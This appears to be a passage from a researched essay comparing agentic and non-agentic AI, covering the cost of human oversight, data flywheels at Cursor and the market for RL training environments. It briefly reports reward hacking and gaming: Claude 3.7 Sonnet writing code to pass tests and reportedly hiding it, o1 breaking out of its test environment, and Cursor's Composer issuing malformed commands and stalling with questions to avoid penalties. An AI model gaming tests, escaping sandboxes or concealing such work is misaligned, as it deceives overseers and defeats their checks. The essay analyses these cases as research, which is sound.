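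Game-playing agents became extraordinarily skilled, but only at their own games. General ability came instead from networks trained to predict the next piece of text. OpenAI worked on both with very unequal amounts of hardware. By its own figures, in June 2018 it was training its Dota agents on 256 GPUs and 128,000 CPU cores, while its first GPT language model had taken a month to train on 8 GPUs.

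Text prediction had a large practical advantage over training agents from scratch. An agent that starts by clicking at random on a shopping website will almost never complete a purchase, so it gets hardly any reward to learn from. A text predictor can learn at every step by comparing its guess with the correct answer, and the internet has text on almost every subject. Learning to predict this text also gives the network much of the knowledge an agent would need to act sensibly.

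Research on large language models grew after the models had shown results. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counted papers at five leading conferences from 2017 to 2025. Large language models were among the ten largest topics over the whole period at all five, even at CVPR, a computer-vision conference that had no papers on them before 2020. At ACL, the main conference on language processing, the number of papers on them rose from 5 in 2022 to 447 in 2025.

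Developers then turned the text predictors into agents. *Agentic AutoSurvey* (2025) traces this work to the recognition that language models had latent abilities to reason and plan, which suitable prompts and surrounding software could bring out. Staufer and colleagues examined 30 prominent agents and found that nearly all depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

A text predictor has no goals of its own, so this was a case of a non-agentic form of training beating an agentic one that had received far more support. Despite the early investment in game-playing agents, the laboratories changed direction within a few years, whereas neural networks took three decades to recover from neglect. The most likely reason for the difference is that text prediction could use the same GPUs, similar software and the same researchers, while neural networks needed a new kind of processor. A non-agentic design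 that starts from existing foundation models would be closer to text prediction in this respect.

A non-agentic design might still lack two things that helped text prediction win. The first GPT model was cheap enough for a small team to train, and its results were good enough to justify a bigger one. A design that shows its advantage only at great expense would be harder to keep funding. Text prediction also gave developers more capability, which they could sell. If the main benefit of a non-agentic design is that it avoids accidents, a small demonstration may not impress investors even if the design works as intended.

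The reversal was also only partial, because developers changed how they obtained general ability but went back to building agents as soon as they had it. This is fairly good evidence that agents appeal to developers for reasons other than a head start, since a non-agentic method had taken the lead by then. It isn't conclusive, because some of the earlier investment carried over. Years of work on games had given the laboratories methods and experts that made the second generation of agents easier to build. For example, OpenAI had trained its Dota agents with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, and in 2022 it used the same algorithm to train language models to follow instructions.

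## Why might agents be more useful in themselves?

Gwern Branwen makes the fullest case that agents have an intrinsic advantage in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016, since revised). His economic claim is that a system which acts without waiting for people is faster and cheaper than one which only advises them. His epistemic claim is that agents will also be more intelligent, because a system learns more when it chooses its own computations, data and experiments. If both claims are right, tool AI would lag behind agents even with equal funding.

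### The cost of waiting for people

Branwen starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering which says that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less, because the unchanged steps take up a growing share of the time. His example is a high-frequency trading program, which buys and sells shares within fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, improving the program can never make the system more than twice as fast. A competitor can avoid that limit by removing the overseer.

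The same reasoning applies to slower work. Suppose that an agent needs 100 steps to finish a job and takes 10 seconds over each. Without supervision it finishes in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. If a person spends 60 seconds checking every step, the checks add 6,000 seconds and the job takes nearly two hours. If the person checks only five steps, they add 300 seconds and the job takes about 22 minutes. In general, the total is n·t + k·c, where n is the number of steps, t the time per step, k the number of checks and c the time per check. The table adds a case in which the agent becomes ten times faster and the person does not:

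| Agent's time per step | No checks | Five checks | A check on every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1,000 seconds | 1,300 seconds | 7,000 seconds |
| 1 second | 100 seconds | 400 seconds | 6,100 seconds |

The agent's advantage depends on how often people must intervene. With five checks, supervision makes the original job only 30% longer, so a company might accept it even if it made the job only slightly safer. With a check on every step, the job takes seven times as long. Supervision also causes a proportionally greater delay as AI improves. The faster agent finishes an unsupervised job in a tenth of the time, but finishes a fully supervised job only 13% sooner. Branwen therefore expects growing pressure to remove people, even where the AI that replaces them is worse in some respects.

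Measuring elapsed time overstates the problem if one person can supervise several agents, since an agent costs little while it waits. The limit is then the person's attention. In an eight-hour day, someone who checks every step can supervise fewer than five of these jobs, while someone who makes five checks per job could supervise 96 by keeping four or five agents running at once.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has run into this limit itself. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 employees' agents were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Press accounts differ on how much this slows the agents. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents spend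 about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, attributes 80% of session delays to such waiting, which is a weaker claim. If Business Today is right, removing every wait would cut sessions to about a fifth of their length. But some of the waiting may have nothing to do with safety checks, because agents also wait when their users are away.

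The example leaves out what the checks achieve. A 60-second check is worth making if it saves more than 60 seconds on average. If a mistake would take an hour to repair, the check must have more than a 1 in 60 chance of preventing one. If the repair would take a thousand hours, a chance above 1 in 60,000 is enough. Supervision is therefore a serious handicap in work with many quick, reversible steps, such as editing code that has good tests, and a smaller one in dosing patients.

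The number of separate actions also matters. A tool that translates a document or predicts a protein's shape delivers the whole result at once, and the user can check it once. In a long job, on the other hand, the example is generous to tool AI, because it assumes that the system carries out each step after approval. The user of a tool in Karnofsky's sense has to do that too. (An ordinary program can run a fixed sequence of steps, so some of the saving doesn't require an agent.)

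Branwen also argues that human involvement can make the results worse. He cites advanced chess, in which players use chess programs during the game. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, they mainly chose among moves that the programs suggested. By about 2007, in his account, players were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. He adds that human error now causes the great majority of airline accidents. This is weaker evidence, because pilots take over in the situations that an autopilot handles badly, and accident records don't include the crashes that pilots prevent. Chess also has exact rules and programs far stronger than any human, so its lesson applies best where the AI is clearly superior.

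Branwen's last economic argument is a reply to Karnofsky, who used Google Maps to show how useful a tool can be. Branwen says its users want to arrive without having to drive, rather than to get good advice about a route. He grants that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he expects people to prefer agents unless they are considerably worse.

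The engineer Eric Drexler disagreed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report on what he called comprehensive AI services. He argued that AI could become as broadly capable as any general agent through a growing collection of services that each do a limited task, including developing new services. A translation service and a circuit-design service don't need to share a goal or have long-term plans. Branwen summarises the report as arguing that narrow tool AI wins economically despite the benefits of agency.

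Companies gain from specialisation, and a narrow service is easier to test than a general one. But if people have to connect the services, the burden of human approval returns. If a program connects them by choosing which service to call next in pursuit of a client's goal, that program is an agent. Some of Drexler's services could also act on their own within a limited task. His reply is therefore stronger against a single agent that does everything than against agents in general.

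### How much do people delegate?

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, provides some of the most detailed evidence on demand. Its software sorts conversations into five patterns. Two count as automation, in which the user hands over a whole task, such as translating a document, with or without asking for corrections afterwards. The other three count as augmentation, in which the user works on a task with Claude, has Claude check something, or tries to learn. These categories don't match the distinction between agents and non-agentic designs. For example, translating a document counts as automation, but a system with no goals could do it.

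Usage patterns show no general rush to delegate. Anthropic's *Learning curves* (2026) examined a sample of 1 million conversations from one week in February 2026. Augmentation made up 53% of conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer website, compared with 52% the previous November, according to PPC Land. Businesses that connected Claude to their own software delegated far more. Anthropic's September 2025 report found that 77% of these businesses' uses were automation, compared with about 50% on the website.

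The business share had fallen sharply by February, which PPC Land attributes to a change in how workflows are classified. By then, much of the sampled traffic came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which splits each job into many small requests that the software labels as distinct tasks. The fall may therefore not mean that companies had lost interest in delegation.

The latest report, from Anthropic in June 2026, rates how much Claude decides for itself, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme), rather than giving an overall share for automation. It compares Claude Code with ordinary chat and Cowork (an agent for office work) combined. Claude Code had more autonomy for 26 of 31 kinds of output, and the average difference across all conversations was 0.37 points. About two thirds of that difference came from people delegating more on the same tasks, and the rest from differences in what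 they asked for. For example, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds in chat and Cowork, but a single human prompt in Claude Code. Since Cowork is itself an agent, a comparison with chat alone might show a larger gap.

Part of the difference, 0.26 points, remained when both groups used Sonnet, one of Anthropic's mid-range models. So people delegate more when they use a product built for delegation. Some of them chose Claude Code because they already wanted to delegate, but the product may also have changed their habits. If so, current demand partly reflects what developers have chosen to build, and a well-made tool AI might encourage different habits.

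On Claude.ai, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were more likely than newer users to work on a task jointly with Claude, and much less likely to hand over a whole task. Claude Code users delegated more as they gained experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while those with roughly 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of steps compared with 5%. They seem to have replaced routine approval with monitoring, as the approval example would lead us to expect when most checks find nothing wrong.

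These habits are concentrated in software engineering, which accounted for nearly half of the actions that agents took through Anthropic's business interface in the same study. No other field accounted for more than a few percent. Claude Code also usually worked only briefly without human intervention, for a median of about 45 seconds, although the longest 0.1% of stretches exceeded 45 minutes by January 2026. Programmers can often test an agent's work automatically, so they need fewer human checks than, say, lawyers do. The intrinsic advantage of agents may therefore be large in programming and much smaller elsewhere, at least for now.

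In 2026, Anthropic surveyed roughly 9,700 regular Claude users on what they hoped AI would do to the economy within ten years. Over half described some form of meaningful work in collaboration with AI, and just over half hoped it would automate the tedious parts of their jobs. The sample doesn't represent workers in general, because everyone in it used Claude regularly and about 30% worked in computing or mathematics. Their answers suggest that people want both collaboration and automation, depending on the task.

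### Would agents also think better?

Branwen's epistemic claim is the more surprising one, since answering questions doesn't seem to require agency. His shortest argument is that an agent can do everything a tool can. It can just answer when acting is useless, and do better than a tool when acting helps. The best agent should therefore match or beat the best tool.

Branwen says his argument holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless, and if its gains last long enough to outweigh what it loses by exploring. The argument also compares the best possible systems, but a fair test of intrinsic advantage would compare systems that have received equal investment. A developer who spends part of a fixed budget on teaching a system when to act has less to spend on teaching it to predict. Branwen accepts that agents are harder to build and can need much more computing power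 to train, but he expects them to perform better in the end, and the gap to grow as hardware and data sets improve.

Branwen's longer argument is that a learning system can make choices at several levels, and that at each level a system that chooses will outperform one that follows a fixed procedure. While working on a question, it can decide which parts of the input to concentrate on, how long to keep computing, and when to consult a memory or a database. During training, it can select the examples it will learn most from. It can also request new data where it is uncertain, help design the next network, and run experiments in the outside world.

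Choosing which data to collect helps because a system can already predict most data well and learns little from them. Suppose a chemist wants to know, to within one degree, the temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees at which a compound breaks down. Testing at random temperatures would take on the order of a thousand tests. Repeatedly testing at the midpoint of the remaining range takes only ten, because each test halves the range and 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024. Branwen cites a result in which choosing examples cuts the number needed to reach an error of ε from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε). He presents this as a result for a toy problem, and gains in practice are usually smaller. Adaptive experiments, which adjust to earlier results, can be 50% or more better than experiments that allocate samples evenly.

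Some successes are also so rare that a fixed data set will not contain any. If a robot arm must make eight correct movements in a row to grip a cup, and has ten options each time, random movements will succeed once in 100 million attempts. An agent that can repeat and vary its most promising attempts will succeed much sooner. Records of human experts lack the worst mistakes, because experts avoid them, so a system trained only on those records never learns what those mistakes lead to.

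But a tool can choose data without acting on the world. Karnofsky's version reports what further data to collect and why, so it could tell the chemist which temperature to test next. Ten such exchanges would be easy, but this approach becomes impossible when learning requires millions of attempts, as it did for the Go program AlphaGo. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself. The epistemic advantage of agents, like the economic one, therefore depends partly on how many decisions a person would otherwise have to handle.

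Branwen also uses "action" much more broadly than most people do. He includes attention, the mechanism by which a network gives more weight to some parts of its input than to others. Attention is central to current language models, but they can learn it through ordinary text prediction, without being rewarded for affecting anything. A system that uses it doesn't need goals about what happens in the world. Much of the essay therefore shows the value of selective computation, which non-agentic designs can also use.

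In a different reply, the computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts that agents are useful and doesn't claim that tool AI could bring the same economic benefits. But he argues that most of a current system's intelligence comes from predicting a fixed body of data. He calls the trained predictor an "intelligence forklift", to which developers attach a light adapter that makes it a chatbot or an agent. He estimates that training the predictor took 99.9% of the computation that went into models such as GPT-3.5. He also argues that a model cannot take 3.6 trillion learning steps if it has to act and wait for a reward each time. At one action a second, a single agent would need about 114,000 years, although many copies in fast simulations could share the work.

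This is a strong objection to the idea that intelligence has to come from acting, and the history of text prediction supports it. It is a weaker guide to how much acting adds, because a small share of the computation can produce a large share of the useful ability. Barak was also writing about models from several years ago, and capability gains have since come increasingly from post-training.

Reinforcement learning on language models has borne out part of Branwen's argument. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had used this kind of training to raise one model's score on a difficult mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%. DeepSeek gave the model problems with known answers and rewarded correct solutions, without showing it how people had solved them. The model learned to reason at greater length as training went on, which supports Branwen's claim that a system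 does better when it can choose how long to compute. Today's agents also use search engines, files and other software, as he expected.

Training on prediction first and adding reinforcement learning later also fits Branwen's view. He had written that reinforcement learning is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch, and his example, AlphaGo, began with prediction. Barak and Branwen are therefore closer than they appear, since prediction supplies most of the knowledge and reinforcement learning makes the system better at using it.

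Other parts of the argument remain unproven. Reinforcement learning has not replaced prediction as the main source of general knowledge, and human engineers still make many of the design choices that Branwen thought networks might take over. DeepSeek's result does not show that a system must act in the world to reason well, since the model only answered mathematics questions. However, rewarding success may also make a model goal-directed, so a non-agentic design that avoids this training for safety needs another way to get the same improvement in reasoning.

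### Would a good tool become an agent?

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2012 paper on oracles, argues in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool AI might recommend creating an agent. Suppose someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. One of those resources is the AI itself, which may be more capable than anything else its owner has. For almost any goal, the highest-scoring plan could therefore be to turn the AI into an agent with that goal.

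The plan might not openly propose turning the tool into an agent. If a hospital asked how to shorten its waiting lists, it might receive a sensible proposal to let the tool book appointments itself. The plan could also have staff consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice, which Armstrong regards as an indirect way of making it an agent.

In the comments on the post, one reader objected that a tool told to do something finite and stop would not create an agent, because an agent would not stop. Armstrong answered that "suggest a plan and stop" doesn't rule out a plan that creates one. He is right, but the owner still has to accept the plan, and a tool that scores plans for risk as well as effectiveness might rank it low. Armstrong called the argument "somewhat weaker" than a related one about other AI designs, and said the real question was how far a toy example would generalise.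 The argument also assumes that the AI would achieve the goal better by acting than people would by following its advice. That is Branwen's economic claim, so Armstrong's argument doesn't independently support it. It does show why an owner might give up on tool AI through small, reasonable steps.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that training could produce an agent even if nobody decides to build one. They make this argument in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book about the danger of superhuman AI. Harder and longer tasks require more initiative, so training AIs to succeed at them favours systems that find ways around obstacles. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that AIs "will tend to behave more like agents" as they become more effective.

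Their examples include Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes cheated on programming tasks by writing code that returned exactly the results the tests checked for and, according to users, sometimes hid the cheating. OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to repair a faulty test. Neither company had asked for this behaviour. The examples are good evidence that training for success can produce unwanted initiative. But both models were working on tasks that called for many actions, so the examples are weaker evidence about a system trained only to make accurate predictions.

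Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that developers are trying to build agents because users want them and investors are enthusiastic. Investors' enthusiasm is poor evidence of intrinsic usefulness, since it may rest on the expectation that everyone else will invest in agents too. The argument from training is more important, because it complicates the idea of equal investment. If developers spent the same money on a tool and trained it to succeed at the same long tasks, they might end up with another agent. To keep it non-agentic, they would have to train it for something else, such as accurate probabilities. Any resulting loss in performance on those tasks would be part of agents' intrinsic advantage, and no one has yet measured it.

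## Does using agents produce data that improves them?

If agents improve through use, each customer helps them win the next, and part of their lead is an accumulated advantage. Such a loop is called a data flywheel. For example, a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a fault in a checkout page. The software records which files the agent opened, what it changed and whether the tests passed. The programmer keeps, edits or discards the changes. The developer then removes unusable records, turns the programmer's reaction into a score, and trains the next version to do more of what scored well. If that version is better, more programmers use it and produce more records.

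Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, has published unusually detailed accounts of running such a loop, first with a product that isn't an agent.

### A flywheel without an agent

Cursor Tab predicts the next change a programmer will make and displays it as a suggestion. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept it or keeps typing to ignore it. Because Tab changes nothing until the programmer accepts, it is close to tool AI. It handles over 400 million requests a day (Jain, 2025, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*), so Cursor has many records of which suggestions people accept.

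Cursor uses these records for reinforcement learning. In a simplified version of its scoring, an accepted suggestion gets 0.75, a rejected one gets −0.25, and showing nothing gets zero. Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive expected score only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. At a 40% chance, the expected score is 0.75 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, while at a 10% chance it is −0.15.

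The method needs fresh data because people's reactions to an old version's suggestions poorly predict their reactions to the new version's. So Cursor releases a new version and collects the reactions for the next round of training within two hours. Jain writes that most other developers train on fixed data sets or pay people to label examples, and release a new model every few months.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed. For example, users who had accepted 25 out of 100 suggestions would now accept about 25 out of 79. The main benefit was fewer bad suggestions to ignore, about 54 instead of 75 in this example.

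A flywheel can therefore serve a non-agentic product. It would suit Scientist AI less well, because Tab's score depends on what the user does next. Rewarding a model when users accept its answers encourages it to be persuasive as well as correct, and Bengio and colleagues want a system with no stake in the effects of its answers. Scientist AI's developers could instead record its forecasts and check later whether they came true. That would avoid rewarding persuasion, but a forecast about a drug trial might take years to check, whereas users accept or reject Tab's suggestions within seconds.

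### The same loop for an agent

Cursor later built a coding agent, Composer, and wrote in *Composer* (2025) that its experience with Tab had motivated the work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor applied Tab's training method to the agent. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (short fragments of text) from people's sessions with the current version and converts their reactions into rewards. After an update, it tests the new version to see whether it has become worse, and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours.

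Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. With the improved version, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and delays fell by 10.3%. A company needs many users to detect gains this modest. If half of all edits had survived before, a 2.28% improvement would raise the rate to about 51.1%, and detecting that difference reliably would take roughly 30,000 edits from each version. A rival whose users made 1,000 edits a day would need two months to collect that data. Having many users also helps with training, because Jackson and colleagues found the training signal noisy enough to require large batches of data.

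Training on user reactions can also reinforce unwanted behavior. Cursor at first discarded attempts in which Composer issued a malformed command. Composer learned to issue malformed commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, since a discarded attempt could not lower its score. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it was not penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor wanted Composer to ask questions when a request was ambiguous, but the rate of editing was falling steeply, so Cursor changed the reward to make Composer act more. In this case, the developer's choice of reward pushed the product toward agency, not the data. A company building a tool AI might have rewarded the habit of asking questions instead.

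More autonomy may also slow the feedback loop. Most of Composer's sessions are short, so it receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for hours before returning to the user. Feedback will then be less frequent but more informative, because the user will be judging a finished result.

Live use still only supplements Composer's training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training mainly on simulated coding tasks. The developers started with Kimi K2.5, an existing foundation model, trained it further on code, and then used reinforcement learning in simulations of real Cursor sessions. Usage helped indirectly by showing them what to simulate. They chose a mix of training tasks that reflected common uses of the product, and took test problems from their own engineers' sessions. The median request in these tests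 was 390 characters long but required changes to 181 lines of code. The public tests they compared had median requests of 1,185 to 3,055 characters and required changes to 7 to 10 lines. A developer without users might easily have trained its agent on small, carefully specified jobs.

A company can also buy this kind of data. The Stack reported that SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company, signed a $60 billion deal for Cursor in 2026. PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026) expected the buyer to use Cursor's usage records and coding data to strengthen its Grok models. SpaceXAI has begun to do this. Its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* discloses extra training on anonymised Cursor workflow data to improve coding and agentic performance. The model's scores cannot show how much this data contributed, because other parts of the training also changed. Cursor reports that Grok 4.6 had a longer supplemental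 training run than its predecessor, and that Grok 4.5 regenerated many of the examples used in a later stage. The purchase price doesn't show the data's value either, because it also covered Cursor's customers and engineers.

### Whose work can developers train on?

The loop stops if a developer isn't allowed to use the records. GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, began training on more of its customers' data on 24 April 2026. It now uses data from people on the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans of its Copilot coding assistant unless they opt out. This data includes their requests, the model's output, the surrounding code and a record of what they accepted or modified. GitHub had already trained on Microsoft employees' interactions and says that acceptance rates rose in several programming languages, though it gives no figures. Anthropic also has a policy of training on users' chats and coding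 sessions unless they opt out, according to FeedBagel's news digest *GitHub Updates Copilot Data Usage Policy*.

GitHub's change excludes its Business and Enterprise plans, and some institutions require that protection. *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* allows people at Washington State University to use Copilot on university code only through these plans, unless they have turned off AI training on a personal plan and obtained written approval. The exclusion may hurt agents more than assistants, because AI developers may be losing records from the customers who delegate most. In Anthropic's 2025 figures, those customers were businesses.

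Contracts can also break the loop. A start-up that builds its product on another company's model will have records of the model's attempts and customers' reactions to them. If the supplier's terms forbid using the model's output to train a competitor, the start-up can't use those records to build a replacement. It also can't easily get similar data elsewhere. GitHub, for example, says it will not share its data with outside model providers.

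### When does usage data give a lasting lead?

The economists Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, modelled two firms whose products improve with use. A product is worth s + f(N) to a customer, where s is its value without any usage data and f(N) is the value added by learning from N earlier periods of sales, up to some ceiling. Either firm can cut its price now, even below cost, to gain customers whose data will make the product more valuable later. The outcome therefore depends on how much each firm's product would be worth over time if that firm won, which depends only partly on the data it already has.

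Suppose that each period of sales adds 1 to a product's value, up to a ceiling of 10. The incumbent has reached the ceiling, the entrant has no data, and both give each future period 10% less weight than the one before. If the entrant wins, learning will add 0 to its product's value in the first period, then 1, then 2, and so on up to 10, for a weighted average of about 5.9. The entrant will therefore win if its product is better than the incumbent's by about 4.1 (10 − 5.9) before learning, even though its lack of data puts it 10 behind on the first day. If the product could learn everything in two periods, gaining 5 in each, the entrant would need an advantage of only about 1.5, so a lead in data protects the incumbent less when returns diminish quickly.

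In this basic version of the model, the firm that creates more total value for buyers and sellers always wins, so a lead in data does not by itself lock in the worse product. That can change if customers want to choose the product that others will choose and expect the incumbent to win. Hagiu and Wright conclude in *Data-enabled learning*, a later article on policy, that network effects based on data are usually weaker than ordinary ones and less likely to cause lock-in. The model assumes that everyone has complete information and leaves out harm to third parties.

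Hagiu and Wright, in *Is knowledge power?*, explain which products keep benefiting from more data. A smart thermostat soon learns when its owner likes the house to be warm, so rivals need only modest usage to catch up. A driver-assistance system has to deal with events as rare as dust storms, and improving its accuracy from 99% to 99.99% may be worth more than all the earlier improvement. A lead built on data lasts only if the data stay relevant and rivals can neither get a substitute nor copy the improvements.

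Agents that do long jobs are more like driver assistance. If an agent must complete 100 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of success, it finishes the job correctly 37% of the time. If the chance rises to 99.9% per step, it finishes correctly 90% of the time. Someone who asks an assistant a single question would barely notice the same improvement. Records of rare failures may therefore stay useful for training agents long after an assistant has learned most of what it can from its users, although the difference shrinks if agents can notice and repair their own mistakes.

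However, some of the data quickly lose their value. Cursor trains on reactions to the current version, so last year's reactions would be of little direct use to it, though the model keeps what it learned from them. A newcomer would need a steady supply of users, but it wouldn't have to match Cursor's whole history. Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data Layered Power*, similarly argues that market power depends increasingly on control over future data and feedback, and less on the size of existing data sets. But *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, from the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, argues that developers can buy training data or get it free, so access to data isn't currently a barrier. This is more convincing for text and code than for reactions to a developer's own product, which only that developer can collect. There is little evidence to settle the matter. The International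 Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), also sceptical of regulation, points out that few economists have studied these effects with real data, and Hagiu and Wright's model is purely theoretical.

### Why did chat assistants lose their head start?

ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users before agents were common. According to Cursor's technical report, published in March 2026, coding agents became widely used only in the preceding year. Developers moved to agents even though assistants had more usage data, so having the most usage data does not guarantee that a design will prevail. Ordinary assistants are not strictly non-agentic, but they are the closest to a non-agentic design that has ever had a large lead in users.

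In Hagiu and Wright's model, such a reversal can happen if the entrant has more to learn from each use. In the example above, suppose each period adds 2 to the entrant's product instead of 1, up to a ceiling of 20. The average value of its learning rises to about 11.7, compared with the incumbent's 10, and it can win even if its product starts out 1.7 worse. Agents could have overtaken assistants this way if they do learn more from use.

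The model describes rival firms, but OpenAI and Anthropic each sell both designs and can offer agents to their existing chat users. What the companies learned from conversations, such as how people phrase requests and which mistakes annoy them, can also help train agents. Agents could also acquire many of their early skills from simulated tasks, before they had many users. The flywheel is therefore a poor explanation of how agents got ahead, though it may help them stay ahead.

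Records of agents' actions probably contain information that most conversations lack about whether an attempt worked. When someone asks a chatbot how to repair a program, the chatbot's developer sees the advice but often never learns whether the repair worked. An agent's record includes the command, the computer's response and the test results. Some software is also hard to describe to a model in words, as Federico Cassano of Cursor explains in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, but a model can learn how the software behaves by using it during training.

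Hagiu and Wright give an older example. The start-up x.ai (not Musk's company) made an agent that arranged meetings by email. In 2015 its founder, Dennis Mortensen, was asked whether Google's enormous store of emails and calendars was a threat. He answered that Google had no data at all for this purpose. Old emails contain no negotiations between an agent and a person, and nobody can work out afterwards how a person would have replied to a message the agent never sent. Mortensen had an obvious interest in saying so, but his reasoning is sound, because a developer has to try an action to learn its effects.

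Still, a system doesn't have to be an agent for its developer to record what happens after someone uses its output. People often paste an error message back into a chat, and Tab's developers can see at once whether a programmer accepted its suggestion. A tool for planning drug trials could record which design the team chose and how many patients it recruited. Agents produce such records automatically as they work, while a tool's developers have to arrange to collect them. Nobody seems to have trained copies of one model on equal amounts of conversation and action data to measure how much this difference matters.

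## What do training environments and shared tools add to agents' lead?

Agents learn many of their skills in simulations called RL environments, and an industry has grown up to build them. Each environment is a practice version of a program or workplace, where a model attempts tasks and an automatic grader scores the results. Developers have paid for these environments mainly to train agents. How much the environments add to agents' lead depends on how much of this work a non-agentic design could also use.

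Barber and Denain published the most detailed public account of the industry in January 2026, in a newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI progress. They spoke to nine people and got written answers from nine more. All 18 worked for environment start-ups or AI developers, so they knew the prices but also had reasons to think environments are important.

### How a model learns from an environment

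One of Barber and Denain's example environments is a copy of Excel. The environment consists of the actions the model can take, such as clicking a button or typing into a cell, and the context that determines what each action does, including the program and its files. A task adds an instruction, such as "make a pivot table that summarizes revenue by region", and a grader that compares the result with a correct table. One copy of Excel can support hundreds of tasks.

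The model reads the instruction, takes an action, observes what changed, and continues until it submits a table. It attempts the same task many times because the training method compares attempts. Suppose 16 of 64 attempts succeed. If a success scores 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.25. In a simple version of the method, each successful attempt gets a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and each failed one gets −0.25. Training then reinforces the actions in the successful attempts and discourages those in the failed ones.

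If all 64 attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. Several interviewees therefore wanted tasks that the current model completes at least 2% or 3% of the time. At 2%, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73%. An agent that occasionally succeeds at a hard task can learn from it, while a weaker system must start with easier tasks, which is one source of increasing returns.

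Interviewees worried most about models that earn a high score without doing the work. A model asked to fix a bug might find a later version of the code that already contains the fix. Builders need many rounds of changes to prevent this, which helps explain why good environments are expensive.

### What environments cost

Barber and Denain give these prices:

| What the developer buys | Price |
|---|---|
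| A copy of a simple website | About $20,000 |
| A high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task | Usually $200–2,000 |
| One especially complex programming task | $20,000, but rarely |

The figure for complex products comes from a single interviewee. The figure for websites comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, whose *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) also reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of website copies to develop ChatGPT Agent. Two hundred copies would have cost about $4 million. Two founders separately told Barber and Denain that a developer pays roughly four to five times as much to be the only customer.

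Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a single year, according to a September 2025 report in The Information cited by Barber and Denain. This is the largest reported sum, though it reflects talks rather than actual spending. By comparison, OpenAI's spending on computing power for research and development was projected to reach about $19 billion in 2026. Barber and Denain conclude that computing will cost far more than environments, even after allowing for Anthropic's smaller size.

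For a single task, the two costs are much closer. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (2025), Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu assume that each attempt will soon take 500,000 tokens, that the computing power could otherwise earn $15 per million tokens, and that the model makes 64 attempts. That comes to 0.5 × $15 × 64 = $480, or $2,400 if the developer uses the task in five training runs. Saving a few hundred dollars on a worse task would then be a false economy. The three work for Mechanize, which sells environments, so they benefit from this conclusion. Their $15 figure was also a retail price. With attempts of 100,000 tokens, which they considered typical at the time, the total falls to $480, but that is still within the usual price range of a task. A non-agentic project with plenty of computing power would still need good material to train on.

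### The market in late 2026

Figures for two suppliers suggest fast growth. Scale AI, a large data supplier, said in February 2026 that nearly half of its new data-training projects involve RL environments, according to Fortune. That share is based on the number of projects, not revenue. Fleet, which sells copies of popular applications, grew from $1 million in annualized revenue to more than $60 million in roughly a year or less, according to one unnamed person who spoke to The Information.

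Halluminate, which has only nine employees, builds simulations of financial work. Its chief executive, Jerry Wu, said in *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) that its customers include four of the five leading American developers of closed models. He put its annualized revenue above the "mid-eight figures", which suggests roughly $50 million.

Some suppliers are also combining. Mercor, which hires experts to write tasks and graders, announced in July 2026 that it would buy Deeptune, which had recreated hundreds of business applications, according to Foody (2026) in *Mercor to acquire Deeptune*. Lazarus (2026) reported in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* that the companies didn't disclose the price, and that Foody, Mercor's chief executive, said Mercor had reached $2 billion in annual recurring revenue. That figure covers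 the whole company, not just spending on environments. Mercor had bought another environment builder, Sepal AI, by February, according to *Mercor Acquires Sepal AI* (2026), a notice from Orrick, a law firm that advised on the deal.

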